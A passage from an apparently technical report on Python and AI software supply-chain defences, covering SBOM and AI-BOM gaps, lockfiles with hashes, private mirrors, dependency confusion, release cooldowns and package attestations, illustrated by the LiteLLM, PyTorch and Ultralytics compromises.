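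Changing the tool or its version can change an inventory even when the software stays the same. Wang and colleagues repeated their runs a year later with newer versions of the same six tools. For Python projects, a tool's old and new lists matched on only 47% of packages on average. An auditor who compares this month's SBOM with last month's should make both with the same version of the same tool.

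### Missing links between packages

Dependency links show why a package is on a machine, but many SBOMs don't have them. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) reports measurements for 78,612 SBOMs that developers had committed to public code repositories. Of the 77,092 that a program could read, 52.9% had no dependency field. In another 8.8%, most components had no link to anything. Almost half of the files came from one company's automated run, but 42.3% of the rest also had no dependency field.

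Microsoft's tool nearly always fills in the field, but it links every package directly to the project. Its SBOM would therefore list LiteLLM without showing which plugin needed it.

Missing links are dangerous when a security team dismisses warnings about any package that no chain of links connects to the application. The common justification is that the application cannot reach such a package's flaws. Zięba-Kozarzewski applied this rule to 18 test SBOMs, and it suppressed 5 of 14 confirmed vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, including Log4Shell, a severe 2021 flaw in a Java logging library. All five were in one deliberately vulnerable application, so the result shows that the rule can hide serious flaws but not how often it does. The rule is even less safe for malware with a startup hook, which runs whether or not any link leads to it.

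Image scans, by contrast, list too many entries. Zięba-Kozarzewski's Syft scan of a PyTorch image listed 11,214 components with 781 links, and 97.1% of the components had none. Most of the unlinked components were individual files. Only 5.8% of entries with a package URL had no links, so filtering for entries with a package URL first makes the list far more usable.

### What AI inventories miss

**Native libraries.** A wheel can contain compiled libraries from other projects, often written in C or C++. The packaging tool auditwheel copies them in so that the wheel works on many Linux systems. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of igraph, a Python package for network analysis whose wheel contains a copy of the XML library libxml2 from a Red Hat package. pip lists only igraph, and the operating system's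 package manager doesn't list the copy either. Among the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages, only 1,878 include such libraries directly, but through transitive dependencies they affect 28% of PyPI.

Identifying these copies takes some work. In the 50 libraries that Python packages most often bundle, 66% store the version in a form that a plain text search cannot recover, and another 10% don't store it at all. Alexopoulos and colleagues' tool, PyXSieve, works in two steps:

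1. It hashes the parts of the file that packaging leaves unchanged, including the machine code, and looks for the same hash in a database of files from Linux distributions. A match gives the exact distribution package and version.
2. If nothing matches, it assumes that the package's developers compiled the library themselves, and usually calls the library's own version function.

PyXSieve identified 73.4% of the copies it examined, and 94.9% of those from projects with at least one published vulnerability. On a benchmark of 217 files, every vulnerability it reported was real, while four other tools had at most 32.9% precision. Those tools often missed that a Linux distribution had fixed a flaw without changing the library's main version number. The benchmark favours PyXSieve, because its own hash matching supplied the correct answer for 188 of the files. In a separate check of the second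 step, the researchers traced 97 files by hand and confirmed the result for all of them.

The first step also helps check for tampering, because a match shows that the library's machine code is identical to what the distribution shipped. The lack of a match is only weak evidence of tampering, since about half of the copies don't come from a distribution.

**CUDA.** Nvidia's CUDA libraries, which run calculations on its graphics chips, can be installed in several ways. Recent PyTorch wheels on PyPI for Linux install them as separate packages with names such as `nvidia-cublas-cu12`, which pip lists. Other wheels bundle the libraries, so pip lists only `torch`. The container software usually attaches the driver library from the host at startup. An inventory of a GPU server therefore needs entries for both the host and the container.

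**Import names.** Some tools work out dependencies from the `import` lines in code, but Python programs import opencv-python as `cv2`. Wang and colleagues point out that tools unable to handle this may look up the wrong package. They would then attach the wrong version and warnings to the entry.

**Notebooks and startup scripts.** Researchers often install packages from a cell in a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code and results. `requirements.txt` doesn't record these installs. Wang and colleagues excluded notebook projects from their true list, so their figures probably overstate how well the tools work on research code. Coding agents that install packages while they work cause the same problem. The practical solution is to take the inventory from the running environment and repeat this whenever a job starts.

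**Build tools.** Even a complete SBOM of LiteLLM in March would not have listed Trivy, because the scanner ran in the release pipeline and was not part of the package. GitHub's SBOMs do include the GitHub Actions a project uses, but an Action's version is often a tag, which attackers can move to a different commit, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. The inventory should therefore record each Action's commit hash, which identifies the code itself.

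### What an AI-BOM adds

An SBOM has no natural place for the data that a model learned from, so an AI-BOM extends it to models and datasets. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added 36 fields for this, according to Rajbahadur and colleagues. The fields cover a model's architecture, training data, evaluation results and known limitations, and a dataset's origin, size, intended use and sensitive contents. CycloneDX also has AI extensions.

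For an audit, the most useful addition is the record linking datasets to training runs and the resulting weights. If a malicious package turns up on a training cluster, that record shows which models the cluster produced while the package was there. However, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that the SPDX and CycloneDX extensions do not cryptographically tie a model's weights to the listed data and code, so a reader cannot verify that those inputs produced the model. Their objection is sound, although they are promoting a rival format.

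Public models rarely come with enough information to fill in an AI-BOM. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% of the AI-BOMs listed a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful.

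The generator may cause part of this gap. The fields for intended use and training information were empty for every model, which suggests that it doesn't extract them. The score is also a weak guide for a security audit, because none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues tabulated is a hash of the weight files.

A company that trains its own models can collect better information during the run. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes a generator built on MLflow, a common system for recording training runs. The generator fills in fields using both fixed rules and language models, so someone should check the model-written entries.

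### Which rules ask for an SBOM

From 11 December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. An SBOM that meets only this minimum could leave out a package like LiteLLM that another dependency brings in. US Executive Order 14028 of 2021 made SBOMs an expectation for software sold to the federal government. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide software security memos that followed the order, and agencies now decide for themselves whether to ask for an SBOM.

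### Searching the list when a bad version is announced

An SBOM can feed an automatic lookup in the OSV vulnerability database, but the lookup needs an exact version. When Bhuiyan and colleagues queried version 77.0.3 of the build tool setuptools, OSV returned two vulnerabilities. When they left out the version, it returned six, with no indication of which applied.

On the first day of an attack the database may have nothing, as with LiteLLM in March. The faster method is to take the name from the announcement and search the organisation's own SBOMs. For a folder of CycloneDX files, one command does it:

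```
jq -r '.components[]? | select(.name == "litellm")
  | [input_filename, .version, .purl] | @tsv' sboms/*.json
```

The command prints a line for every SBOM that lists LiteLLM, whatever the version. A line with 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 means that the machine had a malicious release. If the version is blank or a range, someone has to check the machine itself. The search should include these lines because so many Python entries have no exact version. The search is also worth repeating with looser matching, because Wang and colleagues found tools that put a prefix such as `pip:` before the name. If the SBOM has dependency links, they show which application brought LiteLLM in.

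A clean inventory today doesn't show that a machine was never compromised. If the example server restarted on 25 March, its start script would have fetched a sound version of LiteLLM, and a new inventory would look fine even though the malware had already had a chance to steal the keys. An organisation therefore needs to keep a dated inventory for every build and every start. If it hasn't, the build logs may show what was installed. pip ends a successful installation by printing the name and version of each package it installed, so searching the logs for `litellm-1.82.8` can find machines that installed that version, including ones that no longer exist.

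## Controlling which versions can be installed

Both malicious LiteLLM releases spread quickly because installers fetch the newest version by default. An organisation can restrict which versions they install by listing the exact files it accepts (a lockfile), making every machine install from a server it controls (a private mirror), or refusing releases younger than a set age (a cooldown).

### Lockfiles and hash checking

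A tool creates a lockfile by resolving a project's requirements once, as an ordinary install would, and recording the result. The team then stores the file with its code. PyPI names three ways to make one for Python: `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` and pipenv. pip's guide to repeatable installs gives an example of an entry:

```
FooProject == 1.2 --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
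```

The long string is the file's SHA-256 hash, which changes if a single byte of the file does. When an engineer installs from this list, pip does the following:

1. It takes the version from the entry and ignores anything newer.
2. It downloads the file and computes its hash.
3. It compares the result with the hash in the entry.
4. If the two differ, it stops with an error before it unpacks the file or runs any build code.

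According to the pip documentation, putting a hash on one requirement makes pip check hashes for all of them and reject any package without one, including packages that only another package needs. If a package is missing from the list, the install fails instead of silently downloading the latest version. pip 26.2 added an option, `--no-require-hashes`, that turns off this automatic behaviour, according to its release announcement. Auditors should look for it in build scripts.

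Each file in a release needs its own hash. LiteLLM 1.107.0 came as seven wheels for different operating systems, so a lockfile that pins it needs all seven hashes if the whole team is to use it. The `pip hash` command computes these hashes, and its documentation gives packages with several archives as the main reason to use it.

`pip freeze` prints package names and versions but no hashes, so its output is not a lockfile, although many teams use it as one. A real alternative, `pip lock`, is in development and writes a standard file called `pylock.toml`. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about software security, tried it on two of his own packages and got a 519-line file covering them and their dependencies.

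A matching hash shows only that a file is the same one the tool recorded when it made the lockfile, not that the file is harmless. A lockfile created at 11:00 UTC on 24 March would have listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 with its correct hash, and every later install would have passed the check until PyPI blocked the file. For a team with lockfiles, the risk therefore comes when it updates them and the tool chooses new versions.

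Lockfiles also protect only the builds that use them. A library's users receive the version ranges in its published metadata, not its lockfile. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency, and 88% of them accepted the malicious March releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Most of these, 1,388 packages, set only a minimum version, and another 383 set a maximum too high to exclude the malicious releases. An application's own lockfile solves this, because it fixes the versions of transitive dependencies regardless of the ranges the libraries allow.

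### Why a version number alone is weaker

Many teams pin an exact version, such as `litellm==1.80.0`, without a hash. The version pin alone would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, and it protected LiteLLM's own Docker image in March.

Pinning only a package's version number doesn't determine which file the server sends. pip's guide points out that this means trusting PyPI, the certificates that secure the connection, and that nobody can change a package without changing its version. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a file, but some private servers do.

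Until July 2026, a project on PyPI could add new files to an old release at any time. If a release from 2023 had only a source distribution, an attacker with the project's publishing token could have added a malicious wheel to it. Because pip prefers wheels, people who had pinned the 2023 version would then have received the attacker's file. A lockfile with hashes would have prevented this.

PyPI now refuses new files for any release older than 14 days, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*. Its developers discussed the idea in January 2024, but it stalled because some projects add wheels for new Python versions to old releases. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx revived it. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, the discussion among Python's packaging developers, includes the counts they used. Among releases created since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects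 had added a file 14 or more days later. A one-day limit would have disrupted almost twice as many projects, 2,478. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a wheel for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

PyPI's staff knew of no attacker who had used the gap. They warn users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers can't check whether a release is closed. The rule also doesn't protect releases in their first 14 days or packages on other servers, so checking hashes is still worth the effort.

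### Build tools and GitHub Actions

A lockfile for an application usually omits the software that builds it, so its hashes do not cover the build tools that pip fetches for a source distribution. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to refuse source distributions. *Use “pip install” safely*, a developer's guide, gives a command that does this along with the hash check:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all: -r requirements/app.txt
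```

`--no-deps` makes pip install only the packages listed in the file. `--require-hashes` makes pip reject a file that has lost all its hashes, for instance because someone regenerated it with `pip freeze`. Without the flag, pip checks hashes only if the file contains at least one.

Release pipelines also need fixed versions. PyPI recommends keeping a lockfile for the Python packages a pipeline installs, and naming each GitHub Action by its commit hash instead of a tag. A project that had named a commit for Trivy's Action would have kept running the old code when TeamPCP moved the tags in March. PyPI attributes the compromise of both LiteLLM and Telnyx to movable references like these tags.

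A commit hash pins only the Action's own code. If the Action downloads a program when it runs, as many scanner Actions do, the pipeline must also pin that program's version.

### How many installs took the newest version

After the March attack, PyPI used download counts to estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version. The malicious releases were online for 152 minutes and received about 119,000 downloads, or 783 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or 1,490 to 1,980 a minute, and 783 is 40 to 53% of that rate. PyPI used a middle rate of about 1,700 a minute for its estimate.

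Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0 in the October attack. This is about half the number expected from March's share.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of malicious releases | 119,000 | 49,000 |
| Minutes online | 152 | 101 |
| Malicious downloads per minute | 783 | 485 |
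| Usual installs per week | 15 to 20 million | 23 million |
| Usual installs per minute | 1,490 to 1,980 | 2,280 |
| Share that took the newest version | 40 to 53% | 21% |

The share may not really have halved in seven months, because the March and October figures aren't strictly comparable. PyPI counted the March downloads itself. According to The Vanguard USA, Wiz's October count comes from ClickPy, a public service for analysing PyPI's download data, which may not count automated copying by mirrors in the same way. The weekly totals come from PyPI for March and from the security company Socket for October.

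Both calculations compare a weekday midday in Europe with an average that includes nights and weekends. LiteLLM probably gets more installs than average at that time, so both shares are probably too high. The result also depends on the period chosen. FutureSearch's count for the first 46 minutes of the March attack gives a share of 52 to 69% by the same method.

Part of the fall is probably real, because by October pip supported cooldowns, the most widely used update bot applied one by default, and LiteLLM's users had already been through one attack. Even so, about one in five installs was of a release less than two hours old.

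### Private mirrors and dependency confusion

A private mirror is a package server that an organisation runs for its own machines. It keeps copies of approved packages, or fetches them from PyPI on request and applies rules to them. The security team can use it to block a version for everyone at once, and can check its logs to see which machines downloaded a bad release. In October, GMO Flatt Security reported that LiteLLM 1.107.0 had harmed no users of its Takumi Guard service, which holds PyPI packages back for three days (ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*). This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible because the release was available for less than two hours, well within the three-day hold.

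A mirror may keep serving a malicious file that it fetched before PyPI removed it, so the security team has to delete the copy by hand.

Mirrors also introduce the risk of dependency confusion, in which a package on PyPI displaces a private one of the same name. pip's `--index-url` option replaces PyPI with another server, while `--extra-index-url` makes pip search both, which allows this displacement.

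Private package names are not hard to find. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) lists leaked lockfiles, build logs and error messages as sources. Dependency confusion became widely known in February 2021, when the researcher Alex Birsan showed that it worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

In December 2022, an attacker got a malicious package into installations of PyTorch's nightly build, a test version published daily. PyTorch's developers host the nightly build on their own server, and their install instructions added that server with `--extra-index-url`. The build needed a package called `torchtriton`, which existed only on that server until the attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. People who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip from 25 to 30 December received the PyPI copy. It contained a program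 that collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into addresses. The program ran only if code imported the package. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

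None of the controls in this section suits nightly builds well. A lockfile for a nightly build is out of date the next day, and a cooldown defeats the purpose of installing one. Teams that need nightly builds can at least keep them on machines without valuable credentials.

For everything else, the safest setup is a single `--index-url` that points to the mirror, with the mirror configured never to look up private names on PyPI. uv, an alternative to pip, has safer defaults because it searches servers in order, with PyPI last, and stops at the first one that has the package. Registering private names on PyPI as placeholders also works, though it makes the names public.

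McCann objects that all such settings fail silently. For example, if a build system sets `PIP_EXTRA_INDEX_URL` to PyPI's address, pip can install public packages again, and nothing in the installed files shows it. He proposes that every package server sign the packages it distributes, so that an installer could reject a package from the wrong server. None of the eight package systems he compares has all the parts this requires. However, if a team created a lockfile with hashes before the attack, the installer will reject a substituted package from any server, so McCann overstates the problem when he describes dependency confusion as undefended at the level of the package file.

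### How cooldowns work

A cooldown is simpler than either of the other controls. The installer ignores releases younger than a set age, to give people time to find and remove malicious ones. According to InfoQ (2026), the pip maintainer Richard Si gives this reason for the feature in pip 26.1. Willison tested the feature three days after releasing version 0.31 of his program LLM. He asked pip for a version at least four days old, and it installed 0.30.

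Most installers have gained such a setting since September 2025. The dates and names below come mainly from Willison's list. The last column shows how to set a three-day wait.

| Tool | First version with a cooldown | Setting for three days |
|---|---|---|
| pip | 26.0, January 2026 (in days from 26.1) | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` |
| uv | 0.9.17, December 2025 | `exclude-newer = "P3D"` |
| npm | 11.10.0, February 2026 | `min-release-age=3` |
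| pnpm | 10.16, September 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge: 4320` |
| Yarn | 4.10.0, September 2025 | `npmMinimalAgeGate: 4320` |
| Bun | 1.3, October 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge = 259200` |

The last four tools install JavaScript packages, but their cooldown settings use different units. The setting is in days for npm, minutes for pnpm and Yarn, and seconds for Bun. An engineer who copies the number 3 from npm's settings into pnpm's gets a cooldown of three minutes instead of three days.

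PyPI advises setting the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it applies to every install without anyone having to remember it. For pip, the setting is a line in `~/.config/pip/pip.conf`. Containers and build machines don't read a developer's personal settings, so they need their own copy.

Tools differ in what they do when no release is old enough. pip and uv apply a strict cooldown. They ignore files that are too new, and the install fails if no older file meets the requirements. A loose cooldown installs a release that is too new so that the build doesn't fail.

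pnpm can do either, as Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains. Since version 11.0.0 it has applied a one-day cooldown by default, but this default is loose. Since 11.1.3, a cooldown that the user sets explicitly is strict, even if it is the same length. pnpm then also checks the releases already in the lockfile and stops if one is too young, unless the user has told it to trust the lockfile. Santos-Grueiro recommends setting the cooldown explicitly for this reason.

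The loose default still lets pnpm install a package that an attacker created this morning under a misleading name, because the package has no older version. Loose cooldowns help against hijacked releases of established packages, which have a sound older version that pnpm can install instead.

pip had a similar gap with lockfiles. Until version 26.2, it did not apply the cooldown to packages from a `pylock.toml` file, so a lockfile could bring in a release from the same day.

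### What a short wait would have stopped

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, 10 on npm and two on PyPI. The attacks date from 2018 to 2026, include the March attack on LiteLLM and the one on Telnyx, and involve 41 malicious releases. Half of the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40.

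In this sample, a three-day wait would have stopped as many releases as a seven-day wait, with one possible exception. Of the 41 releases, 40 were removed within 2.5 days, and the removal time of the other is unknown.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviewed 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026 and also found that a cooldown could have stopped most of them. The malicious versions of chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages that attackers hijacked in September 2025, were online for about two hours.

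These results probably overstate how well cooldowns work. Both collections include only attacks that people discovered and wrote about, and people are more likely to write about attacks that are discovered quickly. Santos-Grueiro's sample also leaves out the 2022 hijacking of the Python package ctx, which went unnoticed for about ten days and would have outlasted a one-week cooldown. The estimate is still strong evidence about the most common kind of attack on popular packages. It also fits October's LiteLLM release, which falls outside the study's definition because it came through the project's own pipeline. That release was online for under two hours, so a one-day cooldown would have excluded it.

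### Who uses cooldowns

Many projects update their dependencies through Dependabot, a GitHub bot that opens a pull request (a suggested change that a developer can accept) for each new version. Opening a pull request usually starts the project's automated tests, which install the new version, so malicious code can run before anyone accepts the change. Since July 2025, GitHub has let projects set a cooldown, which makes Dependabot wait before proposing a newly released version.

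*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found 1,462 that were active and had a usable Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown. The rate was 14% (22 of 162 repositories) for Python packages installed with pip, but the differences between package systems weren't statistically significant. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, around the attacks on LiteLLM and the JavaScript package axios, but the study can't show that the attacks caused the rise.

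Among entries that set a general delay, 64% used seven days. Few projects used more elaborate settings, such as longer delays for major updates, and several of those projects later removed them. No repository abandoned cooldowns altogether.

Of the 92 cooldown adoptions with a stated motive, 83 involved security, and 43 of these were prompted by a warning from a program that checks configuration files, such as zizmor. A default should therefore have more effect than advice, and GitHub has since introduced one. Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

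Auditors should check that a cooldown works. One repository in the study had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. Dependabot ignored the setting, so the repository had no delay. Elsewhere, an unsupported cooldown setting stopped Dependabot from running.

A Dependabot cooldown also covers less than an installer's cooldown. It delays the bot's pull requests, but it doesn't affect an engineer who runs `pip install litellm` or a container that installs the newest version at startup. The LiteLLM attacks reached installs of these kinds.

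### The cost of late security fixes

Waiting is risky when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, so most bots make an exception for security updates. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar bot, propose them immediately. Both rely on published vulnerability reports. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without reporting it, or the report appears a day after the release, the bot treats the fix as an ordinary update and waits.

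pip's cooldown doesn't distinguish security fixes, so someone has to lift it by hand. PyPI gives a command for this, which sets the wait to zero days and names the exact version:

```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D simplepackage==26.3.31
```

The command lifts the cooldown for everything pip installs in that run, including any dependencies of the fixed package. Adding `--no-deps` prevents this when the dependencies are already installed. uv, pnpm and Yarn can exempt individual packages. Exempting one exact version is much safer than exempting a whole package, which would also admit an attacker's next release.

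The delay matters more to teams that update quickly. In Tanaka and colleagues' study, repositories without a cooldown typically took 19 hours to accept an update proposed by Dependabot, so a three-day wait would be a real change for them. A company that updates its training images once a month would lose almost nothing. To deal with the delay, Willison recommends following security reports closely and upgrading by hand when one applies. An inference server that is open to the internet needs at least that, and someone has to be responsible for doing it.

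### If everyone waits

Cooldowns, or waiting periods before installing a new release, seem to depend on other people installing it sooner. If everyone waits a week, no early user's laptop crashes and exposes the malware, so it may still be there on the eighth day.

The March attack is the best evidence for this worry, because a victim, Callum McMahon, was the first to report it to PyPI. PyPI received 13 user reports in total. If every user had waited three days, none of them would have had a broken machine to investigate.

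But scanners had found the malware before McMahon did, and nobody had passed their findings to PyPI. A three-day cooldown would have given the scanning companies three days to report it, and few people would have installed the package in the meantime.

Scanners download new releases even if no one else does. GitHub's database added more than 6,500 reports of malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. Victims probably did not find most of them.

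It is also unlikely that everyone will wait. In October, three months after Dependabot's new default, LiteLLM 1.107.0 still received 485 downloads a minute. The objection is stronger for malware written to evade scanners, which may be discovered only when it damages something. Widespread cooldowns would delay that discovery, but also the harm.

A patient attacker can adapt, for instance by publishing code that stays inactive for two weeks. This is risky for the attacker, because researchers can read the public file during that time even if it does nothing. GitHub lists dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer and compromised build systems among the attacks that cooldowns do little to stop. But the October attack on LiteLLM came through a compromised build system, and a cooldown would have stopped it. Whether a cooldown works depends on how long the malware goes unnoticed, however it got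 in.

### Malware that outlasts any wait

Some malware goes unnoticed for far longer than any practical cooldown. *CHASE* describes a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and had 37,100 downloads. Researchers discovered it in November 2024, but it had been on PyPI since March 2021, so even a one-year cooldown would not have kept it out.

That is about 28 downloads a day, whereas the malicious LiteLLM releases received several hundred a minute. Popular packages have many users and many companies scanning them, and a bad release rarely lasts a day. An obscure package may have nobody watching it, so its age is weak evidence that it is safe. An AI project with hundreds of dependencies is likely to have both kinds.

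Popularity doesn't guarantee quick discovery either. XZ Utils is a compression tool found in most Linux distributions. In 2024, someone who had spent a long time gaining its maintainer's trust added a backdoor to it. Nobody found the backdoor for about five weeks, so a one-week cooldown would have let it through.

Lockfiles don't help if the locked version is already malicious, because they reinstall the same file every time and the hash matches. A private mirror can help if somebody has to approve each new package before engineers can install it, though the approval is only as reliable as the examination behind it. The approver can skip packages the organisation already uses only if somebody has examined them.

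## Checking where a package came from

A lockfile with hashes shows that an installed file is the one a team chose earlier, but not who built it or from what source code. In both LiteLLM attacks, the project's official source code was clean but the published files had been tampered with. An auditor can look for such a difference by reading signed records of how a file was made, or by rebuilding the file from source and comparing the result with the published file.

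### How a pipeline proves its identity

TeamPCP needed only a stolen PyPI token to publish LiteLLM in March. Trusted Publishing replaces such tokens with the identity of the release pipeline:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which GitHub repository may publish the package, and which workflow in it. A workflow is a file of instructions for one pipeline.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag.
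3. The workflow sends this identity to PyPI, which compares it with what the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, PyPI lets the workflow upload for a short time.

If a pipeline publishes to PyPI using only short-lived tokens, any tokens an attacker steals from it will have expired by the next day. Malicious code running inside the publishing workflow can still upload files until the token expires.

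The same identity can also sign the package. The signed statement is an attestation, and both PyPI and npm rely on Sigstore, a public signing service, to produce it. McCann and Santos-Grueiro describe a process with no long-lived key:

1. The workflow presents its GitHub identity to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
2. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to that identity and expires soon afterwards.
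3. The workflow signs a statement containing the package file's name and SHA-256 hash.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature.
5. The registry stores the attestation alongside the package file.

The log is necessary because the certificate expires long before most people install the package. The log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Nobody can delete an entry undetected, so maintainers can also search the log for unfamiliar signatures under their project's identity.

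PyPI displays two kinds of attestation, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026). A publish attestation identifies the Trusted Publisher that uploaded the file. A build provenance attestation links the file to its source commit, build platform and build instructions. An auditor should check which kind a package has, because only build provenance is meant to identify the source code.

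### What to compare

A signature is useful only if someone compares the signer with the one they expected. PyPI publishes the details for each file, and PyPI's *High-performance Rust acceleration for LiteLLM*, the project page of an add-on called fast-litellm, gives a typical set:

| Field | Value for fast-litellm | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| File name | `fast_litellm-0.1.0.tar.gz` | The file on disk |
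| SHA-256 hash | Begins `f891170d` | The hash of the file on disk |
| Publisher | `publish.yml` on `neul-labs/fast-litellm` | The repository and workflow that the project documents |
| Commit | Begins `0d46520` | The history of that repository |
| Branch or tag | `refs/tags/v0.1.5` | The version of the package |
| Log entry | 756897410 | The entry in the public log |

The fifth row doesn't match the first, because the file is version 0.1.0 but the workflow ran from the tag for version 0.1.5. The most likely explanation is a harmless mistake, such as a maintainer creating a new tag without raising the version number in the code. The signature is still valid because it covers whatever the workflow produced. The third row shows that a different organisation publishes fast-litellm, so the signature doesn't make it a LiteLLM product.

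The certificate for a sound release sometimes names an unexpected repository because the project called a workflow stored elsewhere. The certificate then identifies the repository that holds the workflow, and a separate field records the project's own repository. Santos-Grueiro found this in 41 releases of a single package, so it is rare, but a program that reads only one of the two fields can reject a sound release.

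In November 2026 PyPI added a Security tab that warns when only some files in a release have attestations, when files in one release come from different repositories or build systems, and when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than an earlier version. It also warns when a project stops providing attestations. Such changes often have an ordinary cause, such as an organisation changing its name. An engineer who types `pip install` is unlikely to see the warnings, because they are on the project's web page.

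Even a complete match shows only where a file came from. A dishonest maintainer can sign malware, and so can an attacker who has taken control of an honest project's pipeline. Santos-Grueiro examined every npm malware report in GitHub's advisory database from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own Trusted Publishers.

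### Ultralytics: the real workflow, then a forgotten token

In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an object-detection package, the intruder published compromised releases in two ways. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came through the project's own workflow, according to Santos-Grueiro. The intruder published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked, so they could return even after the founder had released a clean version.

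Checking the publisher could not have exposed Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, because they came from the real publisher. Earlier releases had attestations, but according to Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, the other two malicious releases did not. A user who required an attestation for every Ultralytics release would have rejected those two.

A project that adopts Trusted Publishing also has to revoke its old tokens, or anyone who has one can still use it to publish. npm and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, let a package refuse all token uploads. Santos-Grueiro checked that setting against the 41 malicious releases in his collection of stolen-credential attacks. It would have blocked the 20 that attackers published with only a token, but none of the 21 that they published from a maintainer's hijacked account.

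### A rule that refuses weaker evidence

Few people will read attestation fields for hundreds of packages, so the check has to be automatic. Refusing every package without an attestation would block most packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Attestations are more common among active projects. Of the PyPI packages that Santos-Grueiro sampled, all of which had published at least four releases since April 2024, 40% had an attestation on at least one release.

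pnpm, one of the JavaScript installers, offers a milder rule. Since November 2025 its users have been able to turn on a policy called `no-downgrade`, which compares a release with the package's own past. pnpm ranks a Trusted Publisher highest, provenance (npm's name for its build attestation) below that, and no evidence lowest. If a release ranks below any version published before it, pnpm 10 stops the whole installation with an error. A package that never had attestations is unaffected.

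Santos-Grueiro tested the policy on the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages. It blocked 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of the 997 recently updated ones. Most of the blocked packages had no problem of their own. Of the 16 popular packages that were blocked, 15 failed because pnpm had refused a dependency.

One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a security flaw and published the fix as version 7.5.2, with provenance. A month later one of them copied the fix to the older 6.x series and published 6.3.1 by hand, without provenance. pnpm blocks 6.3.1 as a possible takeover because it has weaker evidence than 7.5.2, which was published earlier. Of the 4,516 public GitHub repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the policy,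 994 had exempted this version.

Comparing a release only with others in its own series would stop 6.3.1 from being compared with 7.5.2, but it can miss attacks published on old series. In the March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, the maintainers had released 0.30.3 by hand and the attacker released 0.30.4 from the same account. Neither release had provenance, so a rule that compares within a series accepts both. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found between the two records was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have left alone.

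Exempting old releases works better. With a cutoff of one year, or any shorter period he tried, pnpm blocked none of the popular packages, because semver 6.3.1 and the other releases that had caused blocks were all more than a year old. The cutoff has to be longer than the cooldown, or nearly every release becomes exempt before pnpm is allowed to install it. Of the 588 repositories that set both, 157 had too short a cutoff.

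### How many attacks the rule would catch

The policy needs earlier evidence of a package's origin to compare with. In Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware reports, only 289 of 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) had any. The 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 6.5 to 43.9%, because attacks come in waves and two waves supplied about half of the 289. The policy would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions.

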